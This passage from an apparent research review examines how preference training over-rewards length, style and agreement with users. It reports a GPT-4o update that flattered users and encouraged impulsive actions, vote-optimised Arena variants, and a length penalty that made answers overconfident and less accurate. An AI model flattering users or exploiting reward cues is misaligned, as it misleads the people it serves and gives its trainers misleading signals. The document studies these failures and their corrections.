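Voters' style preferences seem fairly stable. The length coefficient was almost the same in April 2025 as in 2024, and LMArena (2025) found little change in the style coefficients between April and July of that year. If companies were padding their models' answers during this time, voters did not noticeably give length less weight in response.

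The controls don't cover every cue. The data that LMArena released in July 2025 included length and formatting counts for style control, but no measure of tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made the search ranking without style control the default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search.

In May 2026, Arena corrected for two further biases after it began inserting comparisons into ordinary chats. Voters in these chats favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. The correction for position is safer than the one for length, because an answer's position on the screen is unrelated to its quality.

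### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. The downloadable version was different. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to its site, where it ranked below older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (TechCrunch, *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark*, 2025).

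This is good evidence that a company can tune a model to win votes, but weaker evidence that it can do so with a single cue. The experimental version fell in the ranking when LMArena controlled for style and sentiment together, so its style had helped it. The coefficients suggest that length mattered more than cheerfulness, and they don't support the idea that emoji were responsible. LMArena didn't say in its statement what Meta changed in training, and the customised version may also have given answers users had good reason to prefer.

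Selection may have helped too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, by chance.

Arena's rules now address part of this. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires a model scored before its release to be identical to the one the company releases. Companies can still test several variants anonymously, but Arena marks the resulting scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in. New votes remove the advantage of a lucky score, but not that of a variant the company chose because voters like its style.

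### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company started to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the new version had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed the update's changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem.

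An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that flattery lowers the primary reward by 0.5 and raises the reward from user ratings by 0.8. If the user ratings have a weight of 0.5, flattery reduces the total by 0.1, so training discourages it. If their weight rises to 0.75 and users behave the same way, flattery increases the total by 0.1, so training encourages it.

Thumbs-up ratings also differ from the comparisons in most preference data. The user sees only one answer, so they can't compare a flattering answer with a correction. The user may also hold the belief that the answer endorses, whereas the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study judged responses to other people's misconceptions. Agreeing with the user made answers more likely to win even in ordinary preference data, and thumbs-up ratings could plausibly favour agreement more strongly.

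Thumbs-up data may not have caused the problem alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI said in its early assessment that each change might have contributed. The company didn't publish a test that removed the changes one at a time. Agreement is also a broader feature than length, and some of what users approved of may have been real warmth or help.

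OpenAI also missed warning signs before the release. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the update had already trained the model to win.

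## Trials of corrections

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but developers who want to keep training on people's preferences need a way to stop one cue from counting too much. They have tried correcting the labels, the training data, the reward model and the tests that compare finished models. Ignoring the cue entirely is rarely the right aim. In the earlier example of senders who exaggerate, a judge who ignored the cue did no better than one who trusted it completely.

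### Giving suspect labels less weight

The standard Bradley-Terry loss treats every label as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each label its own weight w:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = sigmoid(w × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

w = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a cut-off, and k sets how sharply the weight falls as D passes θ. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05.

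Earlier methods estimated reliability from signs of care or difficulty, such as how long the rater took. Horter and colleagues object that this discounts every label on a tricky question, including those from raters who were not misled. Their D depends on which answer the rater chose, so these raters' labels keep their weight.

One trial of the method used thousands of questions designed to trigger 29 biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated poor raters, rather than using people, by labelling the biased answer as better three times out of four. They then trained a reward model and a 7-billion-parameter policy. After training with the method, the policy gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training and about 2% after training with equal weights.

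Lowering the weight of every label equally didn't help, because it doesn't change which answer scores higher. If the biased answer wins 75% of its comparisons, its best-fitting lead in score is log(3) / w, which is positive for any weight w > 0. The correct answer scores higher only if the labels that favour it get more than three times the weight of the others.

The method needs a judge that can recognise the bias. Compared with equal weighting, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

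Horter and colleagues didn't test length or tone, for which a good judge may be harder to find. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. Such a judge could give full weight to the labels that need discounting. Horter and colleagues' test questions also had known answers, whereas a rater who picks a long answer may be right to do so.

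### Adding pairs in which the cue loses

Another approach is to keep the original labels and add new pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

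The models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority (miscalibration) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, barely changed. The results varied widely between features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration, in points |
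|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the last two results to overcorrection. The reward models had favoured these two features no more than people did, and training on the new pairs pushed both rates below people's. The answer with the feature always loses in these pairs, so a reward model can learn that the feature is bad, when the aim was to teach it that the feature doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues had used similar pairs, in which the formatted answer always won, to create a preference for bold text and lists.

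The small improvement for length may partly reflect noise in the comparison, since the three people who judged each length pair rarely all agreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy on the corrected reward models, so their results don't show how a policy's answers would change.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, trained policies. They took about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, had GPT-4o-mini change the length of one answer while keeping its meaning, and checked whether a reward model then reversed its preference. For 47% of the pairs, the reward model reversed its preference in most of the rewritten comparisons, and the researchers classed these pairs as length-biased.

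Suppose the reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A has been cut to B's length. Kim and colleagues then add two kinds of training pair:

- B beats the shortened version of A.
- A beats a version of itself that has the same length but worse content.

The reward model, not a person, labels B as better, so the method assumes that the model is accurate when lengths are equal. The reward model's results are a reason to doubt this.

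| Test | Original reward model | After augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when voters preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Win rate of the policy trained on it | 28.5% | 32.6% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in characters | 2,048 | 1,118 |

Random guessing would score 50% in each of the first three rows. The augmented model lost its preference for length, but these tests show little sign that it learned to recognise quality instead, and it got much worse on ordinary chat. Even so, the policy trained with it won slightly more often, with answers about half as long. Fixed tests of a reward model can be poor predictors of how well its policy performs, as the training experiments showed, and this may be another example.

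### Separating length from quality

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two output layers, or heads. Training makes one head's score follow response length and keeps the other's as uncorrelated with length as possible, while the two together predict the raters' choices. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other head's score.

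Kim and colleagues built a version of ODIN on the same small model they used for their own method. Its policy wrote answers of about 1,026 characters but won only 11.3% of comparisons. The policy trained on augmented data wrote answers nearly as short and won almost three times as often, so its success wasn't due to brevity alone. (ODIN's original authors used a larger model, which might have done better.)

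The main objection to ODIN and similar methods is that people sometimes have good reason to want long answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a request to "explain to me like I'm five" usually calls for detail, while a question about what makes garlic spicy usually calls for a direct answer. A correction that suppresses length equally for both will make the reward model worse at judging answers to the first.

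The test used WebGPT data, with the pairs divided by whether raters had chosen the longer answer. In the table, "balanced data" means Singhal and colleagues' method of evening out the lengths of chosen and rejected answers before training.

| Correction | Agreement with all labels | Errors where raters chose the longer answer | Errors on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
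| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing the data and ODIN both reduced errors on the pairs where length was misleading, but more than doubled them where raters had chosen the longer answer. The adaptive method, which Bu and colleagues designed, did better overall. It keeps both heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt:

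reward = quality score + a(prompt) × length score

If an answer's length score is one point higher than its rival's, it gains 0.8 points on a prompt where the weight a is 0.8, but only 0.1 where a is 0.1. The reward model learns a from the preference data along with its other parameters.

These error rates measure agreement with raters, so they can be misleading if the raters are biased. If raters chose some long answers only because the answers looked thorough, a good correction should reverse those choices, but each reversal would count as an error in the table. The adaptive method has the same limitation, because it can learn which prompts lead raters to favour length but not whether that preference is justified.

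The trained policies are better evidence. GPT-4o compared each one's answers with those of a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model.

| Correction | Change in answer length | Wins minus losses, prompts where raters chose the longer answer | Wins minus losses, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | −52% | −36 points | −4 points |
| ODIN | −21% | −14 points | +8 points |
| Adaptive | −13% | +10 points | +8 points |

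On prompts where raters hadn't chosen the longer answer, ODIN and the adaptive method performed equally well. The adaptive method's whole advantage came from prompts where raters had chosen the longer answer, as the objection predicts. But GPT-4o may be biased toward long answers, which would help the adaptive method on those prompts. Bu and colleagues also say that they tested only a few datasets, and that not every model and dataset they tried produced excessive length.

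### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed fitting a smooth curve to the relation between length and score. Subtracting the curve's value from each score should leave the part that length doesn't explain.

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a new test of this correction on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy's answer competes with other possible answers to the same prompt, and the correction often failed in that comparison.

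| Prompt | Length of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 0.5 |
| A | 200 words | 1.5 |
| B | 300 words | 0.0 |
| B | 400 words | 1.0 |

The correlation between length and score is exactly zero across the four answers, but within each prompt the longer answer scores one point higher, so best-of-n would select it every time.

In the new test, after the correction, the four more recent reward models scored shorter answers to the same general prompt higher, and the scores of three were more strongly linked to length than before. On school mathematics problems, all five models scored longer answers higher, and the link with length grew stronger in the four recent ones. When the researchers used the corrected scores for best-of-n selection, win rates on the general prompts rose for two reward models and fell for two. Accuracy in mathematics dropped by 3.6 points for one model.

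They also retested a correction from Fein and colleagues that edits a reward model's internal representation. It finds a direction that tracks a bias and removes that direction's contribution when the model scores an answer. This improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models. (Three of the researchers had helped to develop the method.)

### Controlling for length in the evaluation

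Length-controlled AlpacaEval changes how developers compare policies, without changing the reward model or the policies themselves. In AlpacaEval, a language model chooses between a policy's answer and one from a fixed reference model. In 2024, Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto added a regression that estimates how much the difference in length affected these choices, then predicts what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been equally long. Arena's style control makes a similar adjustment for users' votes.

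Controlling for length can change the results substantially. Against the same reference model, Kim and colleagues' corrected policy had a win rate of 32.6% and the uncorrected one 28.5%, a gap of 4.1 points. With length control, the win rates were 37.2% and 19.0%, a gap of 18.2 points. Most of the advantage therefore comes from an estimate of how the comparisons would have gone at equal length. That estimate is fair if the judge was rewarding padding, but it favors the short answers too much if some of the longer ones deserved to win.

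A length-controlled win rate also doesn't show whether a policy has become more confident, more flattering or more heavily formatted. A developer who uses it to choose between corrections could pick one that replaced length with another cue.

### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

*Reward Bias Substitution* tests for such a replacement directly. In the GRPO runs described earlier, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from the reward model's score:

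reward = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

The trial used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each. With λ at 8, every extra 100 tokens subtracted eight points.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
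| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only answer length and a multiple-choice test would have concluded that the penalty worked. Confidence and factual accuracy hadn't changed in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the damage.

The researchers call this *bias substitution*, meaning that correcting one bias shifts the pressure of training onto another feature. A likely explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and many reward models already prefer answers without hedges. But the experiment doesn't establish this. Accuracy could also fall just because a model with less room to write leaves out reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. The result also comes from one small policy and one reward model.

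Length is also linked to agreement with the user. The researchers studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

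### Why a fixed dataset can't show where the bias went

Developers usually test a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed set of answers. This doesn't show what a policy will write after training with the reward model, which depends partly on which features occur together in the starting model's own answers. For example, if the starting model's longer answers hedge more or are more accurate, making them shorter will also reduce hedging or accuracy. Answers collected from other sources may not have the same correlations.

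The paper's main theorem makes this exact. Its proof uses three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters to the developer, but the reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length:

- original reward = length + confidence + quality
- corrected reward = confidence + quality

In the test set, the three features are unrelated. In the starting model's answers, each is normally distributed with a variance of 1, but length may be correlated with the other two. For such a model, training with a KL penalty of strength β moves a feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the outcome of training by

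- confidence: −cov(length, confidence) / β
- quality: −cov(length, quality) / β

The table shows four starting models, with β set to 1.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another cue has shifted |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
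| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same test set, reward model and correction, so any score calculated from that test set would also be the same, even if the developer knew the true quality of every answer in it.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of its objective and that the test answers come from a source other than the starting model. The normal distributions only make the calculation easier. A developer who tests on the starting model's own answers can predict what training will do by weighting each answer by e^(reward/β). This prediction becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

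The definition of substitution is also broader than the word suggests, covering any shift in another irrelevant feature, up or down, as long as quality doesn't improve. Confidence fell in the third row but rose in the GRPO runs. A developer might welcome a fall in unjustified confidence, so the direction of a shift matters as well as its size.

Tests that only rank answers also can't detect changes in the spread of the scores, which corrections often cause. For example, doubling every score leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on policy training as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting point.

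### What to measure instead

According to a companion theorem, a developer can tell which of the four outcomes occurred by comparing a policy produced with the original reward to one produced with the corrected reward. The comparison must cover their true quality and their use of every other irrelevant cue. The theorem is nearly true by definition, because those quantities define the four outcomes. It is hard to measure true quality and to know which cues to include.

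The researchers recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families. They would track the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers, and report the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Even a good result would show only that the bias hadn't moved to one of the cues they tracked.

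A survey of 30 published corrections found none that reported all the evidence needed to establish success. Five had lowered true quality in at least one setting, two of them in the researchers' own retests. Twelve others had improved a policy's answers, but without enough measurements of other cues to rule out a shift to one of them. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of a policy's answers, and none of the studies of the 30 corrections measured a policy's confidence. The survey doesn't show that most corrections fail, since many may have worked without anyone collecting the evidence.

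### Finding the right weight

When a correction has lowered quality, the researchers suggest subtracting only part of the estimated length effect, such as a quarter or a half, and producing a policy at each strength. If some partial correction gives better answers than no correction, the full one went too far. If every partial correction also makes the answers worse, the removed feature probably carried useful information. A developer could also use these runs to estimate how much weight length deserves for a given starting model.

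None of these corrections has yet been shown to give length its proper weight without changing the weight of another cue. Bu and colleagues' adaptive method has the best claim to weighting length properly, because it kept the benefit of length on prompts where raters wanted more detail. Kim and colleagues' augmentation also produced a better policy with much shorter answers, but neither study tracked confidence or agreement with the user.

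ODIN and balanced data push the weight of length towards zero, which makes sense only where extra length is mostly padding. The fitted curve removed the overall correlation between length and reward, but left it in place or even strengthened it among answers to the same prompt, where the policy can exploit it. The evidence is clearest against the plain token penalty, which made answers shorter but also more confident and less often correct.
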